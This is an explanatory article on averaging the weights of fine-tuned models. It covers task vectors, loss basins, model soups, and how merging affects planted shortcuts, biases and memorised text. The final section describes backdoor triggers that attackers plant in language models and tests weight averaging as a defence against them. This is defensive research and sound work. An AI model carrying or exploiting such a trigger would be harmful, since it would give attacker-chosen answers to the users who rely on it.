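# Whether averaging the weights of fine-tuned models cancels their defects or makes them interfere

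## What it means to average fine-tuned models

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output, and training adjusts those weights until the outputs are good. Most developers start with a base model that has already been trained on a broad range of text or images. They then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples for a specific purpose, such as writing code or reading chest X-rays. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually have the same number of weights in the same places, so anyone can average each weight across several of them to get a new model of the same size without further training. Averaging is one form of model merging, and the models being merged are called constituents.

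Fine-tuning brings faults along with skills. Suppose five teams fine-tune the same base model, and each resulting model has a different fault. Averaging the models' weights might cancel the faults, because no two models share one. Or the changes might interfere with each other and leave a model worse than any of the five. Researchers have reported both outcomes. The first resembles genetic recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, which helps a population get rid of harmful mutations.

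### Task vectors and the merge formula

The standard bookkeeping comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θₖ for the weights of the k-th constituent. The task vector of that constituent is the difference,

τₖ = θₖ − θ₀,

which is simply a record of how far fine-tuning moved each weight, and in which direction. A merge of K constituents then has the weights

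θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_K τ_K.

Each λ is a merge coefficient, the number that multiplies a task vector before it is added to the base. With one constituent and λ = 1, the formula gives exactly the fine-tuned model. Ilharco and colleagues used the same λ for every task vector and chose its value by testing on examples held out from training.

When the coefficients add up to 1, the merge is a weighted average of the fine-tuned models themselves. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on small finance and Thai-language models, writes out the algebra, in which the weighted copies of θ₀ add up to one θ₀ and the weighted task vectors are added to it. The plain average sets every coefficient λ to 1/K. *ACLArena* (2026) points out that dropping the constraint lets one scale individual task vectors up or down. A model with two weights is enough to show how much the choice of coefficients matters.

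| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Constituent A | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Constituent B | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Task vector of A | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Task vector of B | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Average (each λ = 1/2) | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Sum at full strength (each λ = 1) | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Both merges lie in the same direction from the base, but the full-strength sum goes twice as far as the average, and with K constituents it would go K times as far. For the first weight, the average is 1.3, which is between the two constituents, as an average always is. The sum is 1.6, which is beyond both, at a value that neither training run reached. People call both operations "merging", so a report that merging worked or failed means little without the coefficients.

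### Why averaging can work at all

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks does not average their outputs, and it is not obvious that the result should work well. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), describes a further problem, which is that the hidden units in a layer have no fixed order. Reordering them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes, so a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent versions. If two networks are trained separately, unit 1 might detect edges in one and unit 7 might detect edges in the other. Averaging them unit by unit would then blend an edge detector with something unrelated in both positions. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this problem because each unit starts with the same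 role in all of them.

Researchers usually picture a network's loss, a number measuring how badly it does on some data, as a landscape. Each setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the altitude there. A loss basin is a low-lying region in which the ground between two low points is also low. To test whether two models with weights θ_A and θ_B share a basin, researchers measure the loss or error rate along the straight line between them, at the points (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B for α from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest value on the line minus the mean of the values at the two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the models are linearly mode connected. The plain average of such a pair is the point α = 1/2 on that line, so it does about as well as the two models, at least on the data used for the test.

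Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found when this property appears during training. They copied an image classifier, trained the two copies on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error at points on the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. If they made the copies before any training, the error in the middle rose to the level of random guessing for every network but the smallest. If they trained a single network for a while and then copied it, the error no longer rose between the two results. The shared training needed was 3 percent of the total for a small network on small images and about 20 percent for a larger one on the ImageNet photo collection.

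Fine-tuning two copies of a pretrained model is an extreme case of splitting late, because the copies share all of pretraining. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet model twice on each of several new image sets. They generally found no performance barrier on the straight line between the two models' weights, and some points on that line did slightly better than either model. Pairs trained on the same images from random weights had clear barriers.

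One explanation for why fine-tuned models can be averaged is that their weights are close together. Song and Zheng show that the loss of two models' average exceeds the mean of their losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L is the greatest curvature of the loss landscape, so the bound is small when the models are close. But distance cannot be the full explanation. On clip art, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a distance of 178 between two fine-tuned models and 822 between two networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, yet there was still a barrier between the networks trained from scratch.

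*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared language models trained from the same base with two different algorithms, a form of reinforcement learning and an evolution strategy, and found no significant barrier between them. When networks have separate origins, the midpoint between them often meets a severe barrier, and their hidden units typically have to be permuted into alignment before a straight path can connect them (*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, 2026). According to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), a shared training history and a very large number of weights make a connection likely, but do not guarantee that an arbitrary set of fine-tuned models will merge safely.

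### What breaks it

The most common way to spoil a merge is to fine-tune the models too aggressively, for example with a high learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. When Ilharco and colleagues raised the learning rate for two image models, one for handwritten digits and one for satellite photographs, the merged model's accuracy dropped faster than that of the individual models. A fine-tuned model can therefore perform well alone and still merge badly. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports that merges also fail with too much weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. A very low learning rate is not ideal either. In *CABS+* (2026), merge performance rose with the learning rate to a peak of 81.3 percent at 0.00002, then fell at 0.00005. At the lowest rates, the fine-tuned models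 had changed more of the same weights.

Training for too long also damages merges, and the basin picture does not fully explain why. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned small Qwen 3.5 language models on five subjects, training for up to five times the length that was best for each model alone. Plain averages did best with undertrained models and had lost 14 to 23 percentage points by the end. Yet the barriers between pairs of models grew only to a moderate height. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that the models never left their common basin, and they credit this to LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method that restricts how the weights can change. They attribute the damage to noise specific to each model, which averaging did not remove. Barriers between pairs are weak evidence about an average of five models, but sharing a basin seems to be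 necessary for a good merge without being sufficient.

### One task or several

Merging can mean either of two practices, and averaging has to achieve something different in each. In the first, all the models have been trained for the same task, with different random seeds or settings. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) named the average of such a set a model soup. In the second, each model has a different speciality, and the merged model is supposed to have them all.

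The formula shows why one should keep them apart. Split each task vector into a part s that all constituents share and a part uₖ that belongs to one alone. The average is then

θ₀ + s + (u₁ + … + u_K)/K.

Averaging K models keeps the shared part, s, intact and shrinks each private part to 1/K of its size. When the models were trained on one task, most of the wanted skill is in s and the private parts are mostly accidents of training, so shrinking them is desirable. When they were trained on different tasks, much of the wanted skill is private, so averaging weakens it. This is a reason to scale task vectors by more than 1/K when adding them, and adding can work well. Ilharco and colleagues combined eight image-classification tasks in one model that kept, on average, 91.2 percent of the accuracy of the eight separate fine-tuned models.

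Commercial developers merge both models fine-tuned for different purposes and equivalent runs of the same training. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on the company's 111-billion-parameter language model, describes training six experts from a common starting model, including one for code, one for safety and one for mathematics, and merging them by weighted average. Cohere then trained six more experts from the merged model, using methods that include reinforcement learning, and merged those. It chose this approach partly so that separate teams could work in parallel, each with its own data and settings, and so that it could rebalance the finished model by changing a few coefficients, without retraining. Cohere calls these merges "soups" too, even though the experts were trained for different purposes, which shows how loosely the term is used. The report lists "seed merging" of equivalent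 runs as a separate technique, meant to reduce overfitting.

Other developers average models that are even more closely related. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the released base model is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, or saved states, of a single training run, and that such averages were consistently stronger than any one of the checkpoints they included. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a final model that averages three checkpoints, weighted 30, 30 and 40 percent, to balance gains from reinforcement learning against an earlier version's slightly better performance in mathematics.

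Many merges fall between the two practices. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) used twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models. The fine-tunes had overlapping or conflicting aims, like those found on a model-sharing site. Merges made by simply adding task vectors reliably outperformed the base model once they included enough fine-tunes, but generally by less than one percent.

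### Defects, and what a merge can do to them

A defect here is an unwanted behaviour that a model acquired in fine-tuning. It can be a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass under them, a bias, memorised private text, or a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour when a certain phrase appears. The term excludes faults already in the base model. Task vectors contain only the changes from fine-tuning, so a fault that fine-tuning never touched stays in θ₀ whatever the coefficients. A defect is shared if all the constituents have it and unshared if only one or a few do.

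In the best case, averaging cancels the models' defects. Suppose two models are fine-tuned on the same examples in different orders, and by chance a certain weight ends up 0.3 too high in one and 0.3 too low in the other. Averaging the models corrects that weight and removes any errors the two deviations caused.

Dilution weakens a defect even when no other model has an opposite change. If one of four models memorised a telephone number through a change of +0.4 to a weight that the other three left alone, the average carries a change of +0.1, a quarter of the original. The effect on behaviour has to be measured, because the network is not linear and a quarter of the change may produce the whole telephone number or none of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes merging several specialists trained by reinforcement learning, treats the same 1/K scaling, where K is the number of models, as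 a nuisance to engineer around because it dilutes the specialists' skills.

Interference occurs when one constituent model loses some of its behaviour because the others changed the same weights. For example, if a translation model depends on a change of +0.4 to a weight and a coding model changes that weight by −0.3, adding both changes at full strength leaves only +0.1, and translation suffers. Two constituents that push a weight in opposite directions are in sign conflict. Methods such as TIES resolve these conflicts before merging, while DARE randomly drops entries from the task vectors. Interference can also occur when the signs match. If the coding model had changed the weight by +0.6, the sum would be +1.0, far beyond the change either model learned in training.

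Cohere encountered interference when merging experts, which it called "collisions". Its engineers looked for collisions by leaving one expert at a time out of the merge and checking whether the others' performance recovered. Even small inconsistencies in style or formatting between the experts' training data caused some collisions. To fix this, Cohere gave every expert a little data from the other domains, and it came to value consistency between experts more than the peak performance of any one of them.

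When two fine-tuned models change a weight in opposite directions, averaging mostly removes both changes. This is called cancellation if the changes were unwanted and interference if they were useful, but the averaging procedure can't distinguish the two cases. How often this happens depends on how the models' task vectors lie relative to one another. Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different image tasks were close to orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply the two changes to each weight and add up the products, the total is nearly zero. They speculated that this is why the tasks could be added with so little interference. That is plausible, but the total can be near zero either because the models changed different weights or because they changed the same ones, in the same direction for some and in opposite directions for others.

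## The view that averaging removes independent errors

If models fine-tuned for the same task differ only because of chance in training, such as the order of the training examples, averaging their weights should keep the skill and remove many of the mistakes. People average repeated measurements of a length for the same reason, to reduce random error.

### Why chance errors shrink

Suppose a team fine-tunes K copies of a base model for the same task. Split each task vector as before into a shared part s, now called the signal, and a private part, now treated as a random disturbance εₖ:

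τₖ = s + εₖ.

For any single weight, assume that the disturbances are independent of one another, that they average zero over many training runs, and that each has variance v, which is the mean of its square. The average task vector is then

s + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_K)/K.

Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum inside the parentheses has variance Kv. Dividing a quantity by K divides its variance by K², so the average has variance v/K. The typical size of a disturbance is the square root of its variance, so averaging four models halves that size and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Most of the reduction comes from the first few models. The second model removes half of the original variance, while the tenth removes about one percent.

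Averaging leaves some error if either assumption fails. The "signal" s is whatever the models have in common, including shared mistakes, so if fine-tuning tends to push a weight 0.2 too high in every run, that 0.2 is part of s and averaging doesn't remove it. If the disturbances are positively correlated, the variance of their average levels off above zero as more models are added.

Smaller disturbances are useful only if they lower the loss. For example, a model might have one weight, w, whose best value is 2.0, and a bowl-shaped loss equal to the squared distance from that value, (w − 2)².

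| | Model A | Model B | Average | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal misses on opposite sides | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Unequal misses on opposite sides | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Misses on the same side | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the average hits the target exactly. In the other two it misses, but its loss is still lower than the mean of the two models' losses. In a bowl, the difference is always (a − b)²/4, where a and b are the two weights, so the advantage grows with the distance between the models. The average has a lower loss than the better model only when the two models miss on opposite sides of the target and the larger miss is less than three times the smaller one.

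Song and Zheng's bound on the loss of an averaged model covers the worst case, in which the loss landscape bulges upwards between the models and averaging works less well the further apart they are. If the landscape between them is shaped like a bowl, greater distance makes averaging work better.

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, extend the argument to a whole network. They assume that all the models and their averages lie in one bowl-shaped region. If N independent training runs each supply one model, the expected loss of the average, measured from the bottom of the bowl, is

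B + V/N.

Here V is the sum of the variance in every direction, weighted by how steeply the bowl curves in that direction, so variance along a flat direction adds almost nothing. B is the loss from the runs being off-centre as a group, and averaging more runs of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

### The first model soups

The usual way to fine-tune is to train many models with different settings, keep the one that scores best on held-out data and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging them instead. Their uniform soup is the plain average of all the models. Their greedy soup adds a selection step:

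1. Rank the models by accuracy on held-out data.
2. Start with the best one.
3. Try adding each of the others in turn, and keep it only if the accuracy of the average does not fall.

A greedy soup therefore can't do worse than the best single model on the held-out data, even if averaging is useless.

For their main experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, 72 times on ImageNet. They randomly chose the learning rate, number of passes through the data, strength of image distortion and several other settings. They then measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five collections of pictures that differ from ImageNet's, such as sketches. For comparison, they built an ensemble, which runs the separate models on each picture and averages their outputs.

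| | ImageNet (%) | Five shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy procedure kept five of the 72 models, and the resulting soup beat the best single model on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. The uniform soup was slightly worse than that single model on ImageNet but 3.6 points better on the shifted sets.

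The uniform soup probably did worse than the best single model on ImageNet because some of the models in it were poor. Wortsman and colleagues observed that uniform soups beat the best model only when all the models were accurate, and their random search included learning rates high enough to produce bad ones. Bad models pull the average away from the target, much as model A does in the second row of the one-weight table.

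*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why the same average wins on unfamiliar pictures. Training data tightly constrain how a model classifies similar pictures, but constrain much less how it classifies different ones. Models that agree on ImageNet can therefore disagree on sketches, which gives averaging more variance to remove. The scores above fit this account, since the two best single models are half a point apart on ImageNet and four points apart on the shifted sets. The paper derives the link between unfamiliar inputs and variance for very wide networks, under simplifying assumptions, so the link is only approximate for a model like CLIP.

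Another possible explanation for the gain is that averaging cancels part of each task vector, which leaves the soup closer to the base model than the fine-tuned models it combines. Moving a fine-tuned CLIP model back towards its base is already known to help on distribution-shifted images. Wortsman and colleagues tested models along the straight line between the base and individual fine-tuned models. The soups did better than any point on those lines, so moving towards the base can't account for the whole gain.

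They also tried the greedy recipe on 58 fine-tunes of a far larger image model, ViT-G. The recipe kept 14 of them, and the resulting soup reached 90.94 percent on ImageNet, a record at the time, against 90.72 percent for the single model that scored best on held-out data. Average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 84.38 to 85.02 percent. These gains are small, but the soup takes no more compute to run than one model and needs no training beyond the search the developers had already done.

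### Why wider angles help

If averaging works by removing disturbances, it should help most when the disturbances are large compared with the signal. The angle between two task vectors gives a way to check. In a network with many weights, independent disturbances are nearly orthogonal to each other and to the signal, so the cosine of the angle between τ₁ and τ₂ is roughly

‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖ε‖²),

where ‖s‖ is the length of the signal and ‖ε‖ the typical length of a disturbance. Without any disturbance the angle would be zero. With a disturbance as long as the signal, the cosine is one half and the angle is 60 degrees. As the disturbance comes to dominate, the angle approaches 90 degrees.

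Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of CLIP models with different seeds, learning rates and image distortions. For each pair, they subtracted the mean accuracy of the two models from the accuracy of the weight-averaged model. This gain correlated with the angle between the two models' task vectors, and the angle was wider when the learning rate or image distortions varied as well as the seed.

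Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They trained five branches from one pretrained model and compared the main directions in which the branches moved. The more closely two branches were aligned, the less they gained from averaging, with a correlation of −0.80. That figure is only a rough estimate, because five branches make just ten pairs and each branch appears in four of them.

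Other researchers have used this relationship to build a merging method called Model Stock, which *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) describes as an alternative to large soups that requires less compute. Model Stock treats the cosine between two models' task vectors as a measure of signal relative to noise, and uses it to merge just two models, layer by layer.

A wide angle isn't always a good sign, though. Two models at exactly 90 degrees would share no signal in this simple picture, and some of what counts as disturbance may be useful skill. Wortsman and colleagues also excluded models trained with very high learning rates from the comparison, because averaging those reduces accuracy.

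### Soups compared with ensembles

Ensembles have a long record of outperforming their individual members, because averaging the outputs of several models cancels errors they don't share. But running K models takes K times as much compute as running one. A soup, which averages the models' weights into a single model, would give the same benefit with the compute of one model if averaging weights has about the same effect as averaging outputs.

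Ramé and colleagues show that it does when the models are close together. The difference between the soup's output and the ensemble's output shrinks with the square of the distance between the models and their average. This lets them carry over a standard result about ensembles. For squared error, the expected error of a soup of K models is

bias² + variance/K + (1 − 1/K) × covariance + a remainder of the order of the squared distance.

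Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, variance measures how much the predictions of individual runs differ from that average, and covariance measures how much the models' errors vary together. A soup works best when its models make different mistakes but have similar weights, and increasing one of these properties tends to reduce the other.

The bias term matters most for defects. Ramé and colleagues found that weight averaging failed on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour goes with the correct label during training and the relationship is reversed in the test. A model that learns to use colour has picked up a shortcut, and if every averaged model has the same shortcut, it is part of the bias. Accuracy scores don't separate such errors from others, so researchers who want to study what happens to a particular shortcut have to plant it deliberately.

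Wortsman and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging more closely. For the midpoint of two models, they derived the approximation

loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ (D − C)/8.

C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the models. Where the loss is bowl-shaped, C is positive and favours the soup. D is never negative, so it can only favour the ensemble. It measures how much the gap between the two models' scores varies across the possible answers, with more weight on answers the soup gives a higher probability. D is small if the models give similar scores or if the soup puts nearly all its probability on one answer. So a bowl-shaped loss doesn't guarantee that a soup matches an ensemble. Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on CLIP models and found that it tracked the true difference closely, except at the highest learning rate.

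Wortsman and colleagues' ensembles were usually slightly better than their soups on ImageNet and slightly worse on the shifted sets. An ensemble built by the same greedy selection reached 81.90 percent on ImageNet, almost a percentage point above the greedy soup, but scored lower than the soup on the shifted sets, at 49.44 percent. Ensembling 20 models that differed only in their random seed made confidence match accuracy better than in a single model, but averaging their weights did not.

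### Where soups fail

The argument holds only if all the models are in the same low-error basin, and a high learning rate can put them in different ones. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one of two CLIP models with a learning rate ten times higher, the error rose along the line between their weights. Their greedy procedure usually rejects such models, partly because they are less accurate to begin with.

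The uniform soup did much worse on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned each of five BERT and T5 language models 32 times on each of four classification tasks, with learning rates that varied a thousandfold. The uniform soup did not beat the best single model in any of the 20 combinations of model and task. For BERT-large, the score for recognising paraphrases fell from 88.8 to 15.8. For T5-large, the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 61.7 to zero, which is no better than guessing. The greedy soup beat the best single model in ten combinations and tied in the other ten.

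The greedy results are thus weaker evidence for averaging than they look, because a procedure that can always fall back on the best single model will seldom do badly. Its success shows only that averaging some of the models helps. Uniform soups of models trained in nearly the same way are a fairer test.

Weight averaging depends on a shared base as much for language models as for image classifiers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averages of language models pretrained separately scored close to random guessing. When the models continued training from one pretrained model, their averages slightly outperformed ensembles.

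### Soups of language models

Several recent projects have run that fairer test by training a few near-identical copies of a language model and averaging all of them. The developers of the OLMo 2 models did this with six mixtures of training data. For each, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, or fragments of text, changing only the order of the data. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the average of the three equalled or beat the best of them every time. The developers then used such averages in their final models. For the 13-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, they averaged three runs of 100 billion tokens with a fourth of 300 billion, which worked better than averaging the three shorter runs alone.

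*Limite 1B* (2026) describes averaging the weights of three runs that differed in data order and learning rate. The averaged model outscored each run and their shared starting model on a set of mathematics problems. In *POINTS-Long* (2026), a report on a model that handles images and text, averaging two versions trained at different learning rates added 0.3 to 0.7 points across benchmarks.

Huang and colleagues averaged 12 checkpoints from a single training run and compared the result with an average of 12 checkpoints, six from each of two runs. The average from two runs performed better at every training length they compared. The theory predicts this because checkpoints from one run share whatever errors that run picked up early, so averaging them removes only the later fluctuations, while a second run has errors of its own.

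Averaging across runs brought modest gains. On a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, the best average from a single run scored 68.55 percent across a range of benchmarks. Using three full runs raised this to 68.96 percent but took three times as much training. When the runs together used only as much training as one full run, the score was 68.72 percent. Going from two runs to five raised the best score from 68.79 to 69.08 percent, with each added run helping less. Huang and colleagues also warn that merging runs whose settings differ too much can produce a model worse than its members.

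Some soups bring no clear benefit. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) averaged four seeds of a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. The soup was 0.3 points more accurate than the average of its members, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.3. The members were already right about 92 percent of the time, so there was little error left to remove, and 743 test questions are too few to detect a gain of that size. Averaging pairs of models with extra training on reworded answer options did produce a measurable gain of 1.1 points. Two seeds disagreed on 9.5 percent of questions, while a soup of two differed from each of its members on 5.2 percent, so the soup was a compromise between them even where its accuracy was no higher.

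The largest test of the 1/K rule used models with different specialities. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained experts in nine subjects, including algebra, physics and coding, from Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They evaluated 10,866 merged models. For a given base model, the expected loss after merging k experts closely followed

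L∞ + A/(k + b),

where b is a small correction. Wang and colleagues explain the shape with the same reasoning as for a soup. The floor L∞ is roughly the loss one would get by adding the mean task vector to the base, and A depends on how much the experts vary around that mean and how sharply the loss curves. Most of the improvement came from the first five or six experts, and larger base models had lower floors.

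All the experts learned from worked solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1, so they probably had a good deal in common. This may explain why an algebra expert helps with chemistry. The curve shows an average over many possible sets of experts, and an individual set can do better or worse. In this experiment, the variation between sets had to disappear once all nine experts were included, because there is only one such set.

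Results are less favourable for models from unrelated developers. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025) averaged four public models with 70 billion parameters, each specialised in calling software tools. The best of the four scored 78.6 percent on a leaderboard for that skill, and their uniform soup scored 68.3 percent. A uniform soup of models chosen for their strength in different parts of the test scored 78.4 percent, and adjusting the merge coefficients raised this to 80.7 percent. The leaderboard has no separate validation set, so Maiti and colleagues chose the models and coefficients using the same scores they reported, and the last figure may be optimistic. When they averaged five models of their own, trained on variants of one data mixture, the uniform soup scored the same as the best of the five on a test of long documents.

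Commercial developers average weights, but they seldom rely on the independence argument alone. Cohere applied the v/K rule directly when it merged models trained with different seeds for Command A. It also averaged expert models with the model they were trained from, which restored much of the long-document ability that specialised training had damaged. This second kind of averaging dilutes the damage rather than cancelling it, because the starting model has no opposite error.

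For its main merges, Cohere set the coefficients by trial and error, raising an expert's share where the merged model was weak. More complex methods did not perform significantly better than a weighted average. Merging took little computation, but checking each candidate against the company's roughly 500 performance measures took a lot. Cohere then trained the merged model further, partly to repair faults that merging had introduced.

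## The same view tested on planted defects

Accuracy scores can't show whether averaging has removed a particular defect, so some researchers have planted defects to test this. They train one model to have a known defect, average its weights with those of models that lack it, and test whether the averaged model still has the defect.

The main experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024, and most of them used models that are very small by current standards.

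### Shortcuts in sentiment classifiers

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, proposed that averaging models preserves what they share and tends to erase what only one of them has. They first tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018, which they fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

They planted a shortcut by adding meaningless marker words to some of the training sentences and letting the markers alone decide the label. In the simplest version, one marker meant "negative" and another meant "positive", whatever the review said. Other shortcuts depended on the order of two markers, on which marker appeared more often, or on whether a third marker was also present. Sentences with markers made up about a sixth of the training data, so the model still had to learn to read ordinary reviews. They trained the model until it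 followed its shortcut more than 95 percent of the time.

Zaman and colleagues then gave each model two tests. The first measured how often the model followed the shortcut on sentences with markers, where chance is 50 percent. The second measured accuracy on the original task. When they moved along the straight line between two models with different shortcuts, accuracy on the original task held steady throughout, but both shortcuts had disappeared by the middle.

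They then averaged six models, each with a different shortcut. The merged model scored close to chance on the shortcut tests and was more accurate on the original task than the six individual models, by a statistically significant margin. Training one model on all six datasets together worked much less well, because it learned most of the shortcuts. Pooling the data doesn't make any of the marker rules less reliable, so training still rewards learning each of them.

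Zaman and colleagues ran a control that helps test whether any disturbance to the weights would have destroyed the planted shortcuts. They trained two models to share one shortcut and gave each a second that the other lacked. Averaging the models removed both unshared shortcuts but kept the shared one, with a small drop in accuracy. In another control, they merged a shortcut model with a model that had random weights at a similar distance from the base. This destroyed both the shortcut and the ability to classify reviews. So averaging is selective only if the other models have the skill one wants to keep.

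A defect can also look shared in a behavioural test when the models produce it through different changes to their weights. The rule based on a single marker gives the right answer on every sentence in the three-marker test, so a model with either shortcut passes. Yet performance dipped partway between the weights of two such models. Zaman and colleagues interpret this as one skill replacing another, with almost no point at which the merged model had both.

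They also estimated which weights mattered most for each skill and measured how much these overlapped between models, from 0 (entirely different weights) to 1 (the same weights). For the original task, the overlap was 0.81 in one pair of models and 0.77 in another. For the models' different shortcuts, it was 0.69 and 0.68. Zaman and colleagues conclude that distinct sets of weights handle unshared skills. The shortcuts did overlap less, as they predicted, but 0.68 is still a large overlap. Some of the loss may therefore come from interference, where one model's changes disrupt another's shortcut, as well as from dilution.

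### Bias and memorised text

The next experiment used a more realistic defect. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned two BERT models to classify tweets whose writers' age and gender were known. In the first training set, men had written 80 percent of the tweets with a positive label and women 80 percent of those with a negative label, while age was balanced. The second set linked the label to age in the same way and balanced gender. The first model therefore learned a gender bias and the second an age bias.

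Bias here is the sum of the differences in how often a model gave each label to the two groups. With two labels, this counts the same difference twice, so a bias of 0.185 means the model gave the positive label to one age group about 9 percentage points more often than to the other.

| | Age gap | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the bias in question | 0.185 | 87.7 | 0.122 | 87.2 |
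| Merged model | 0.063 | 87.1 | 0.047 | 86.7 |
| One model trained on both datasets | 0.099 | 89.4 | 0.033 | 89.4 |

Merging cut both gaps by more than 60 percent and lowered accuracy by about half a point. Two established methods, which remove information about age or gender from a model's internal representations, reduced bias less.

But the two merged figures come from different merges. For the age gap, Zaman and colleagues gave the age-biased model 30 percent of the weight and the gender-biased model 70 percent. For the gender gap, the split was 40 to 60. They chose these proportions using the bias scores, which requires knowing authors' age and gender. Any mixture of the two models carries a little of both biases, and giving more weight to one brings in more of its bias.

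Training on the combined data did better here than it had with the shortcuts. It gave higher accuracy and a smaller gender gap than merging, though a larger age gap. This is because pooling the data changes the correlations. Men wrote 80 percent of the positive tweets in one dataset and 50 percent in the other, which makes 65 percent overall if the datasets are the same size. Someone with access to all the data may therefore do better to train on it than to average models.

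For memorised text, Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on news articles, going over the text ten times so that the models would memorise it. Each copy was trained on 1,000 passages common to all four and 2,000 from its own random sample. They measured memorisation with a ratio based on the difference between each passage's loss under the fine-tuned model and its loss under the original GPT-2. A ratio of 1 means no more memorisation than before fine-tuning, and a lower ratio means stronger memorisation. The last column gives perplexity on new articles, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

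| | Text seen by one model | Text seen by all | Perplexity on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 23.5 |
| One fine-tuned model | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.3 to 35.8 |
| Average of two | 0.48 | 0.23 | 31.6 |
| Average of three | 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
| Average of four | 0.76 | 0.24 | 30.2 |
| One model trained on all four sets | 0.35 | 0.36 | 25.8 |

The shared passages stayed almost as familiar as before, while the unshared ones faded with each added model, but not completely. Even with four models, the ratio was well short of 1, and Zaman and colleagues note that merged models still remember their constituents' training text better than text that none of them saw. The ratio measures only familiarity, not whether anyone could get the model to recite a passage, which matters most for privacy.

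All the fine-tuned copies were worse at predicting new articles than the original GPT-2, and averaging repaired only part of this damage. When the copies were trained for five passes over the text instead of ten, the average of three models reached a perplexity of 23.1, slightly better than the original.

A repeat with BERT gave a less clear result. BERT models that had never seen a passage had a ratio of about 0.25 on it, because learning from other news articles had already helped. Averaging four models gave a ratio of 0.23 on unshared passages, up from 0.15 for the model that had memorised them, so most of the memorisation had gone. But the ratio on shared passages also rose, from 0.15 to 0.17, and perplexity on new text worsened from 6.0 to 6.7, because averaging had begun to remove things the models had in common.

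*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) later examined the distinction between shared and unshared knowledge in image models.

### Hidden triggers

Attackers plant hidden triggers, also called backdoors, to make a model give an answer they choose. The trigger might be a rare word, a particular sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. Without it, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. People who download a fine-tuned model from a public site often can't inspect its training data and don't know what trigger to look for. Averaging is an attractive defence because it doesn't require access to the training data or knowledge of the trigger.

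Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested this defence on BERT models for the same film-review task, SST-2. They trained five compromised models, each with a different kind of trigger, and one clean model. Every trigger was meant to make the model answer "negative". The success rate is the percentage of positive reviews that a model labelled negative when the trigger was present. Clean models make this mistake too, partly because some triggers reword the review, so the clean model's rate is an approximate floor.

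| Kind of trigger | Compromised model (%) | Average with one clean model (%) | Average of five compromised models (%) | Average of all six (%) | Clean model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
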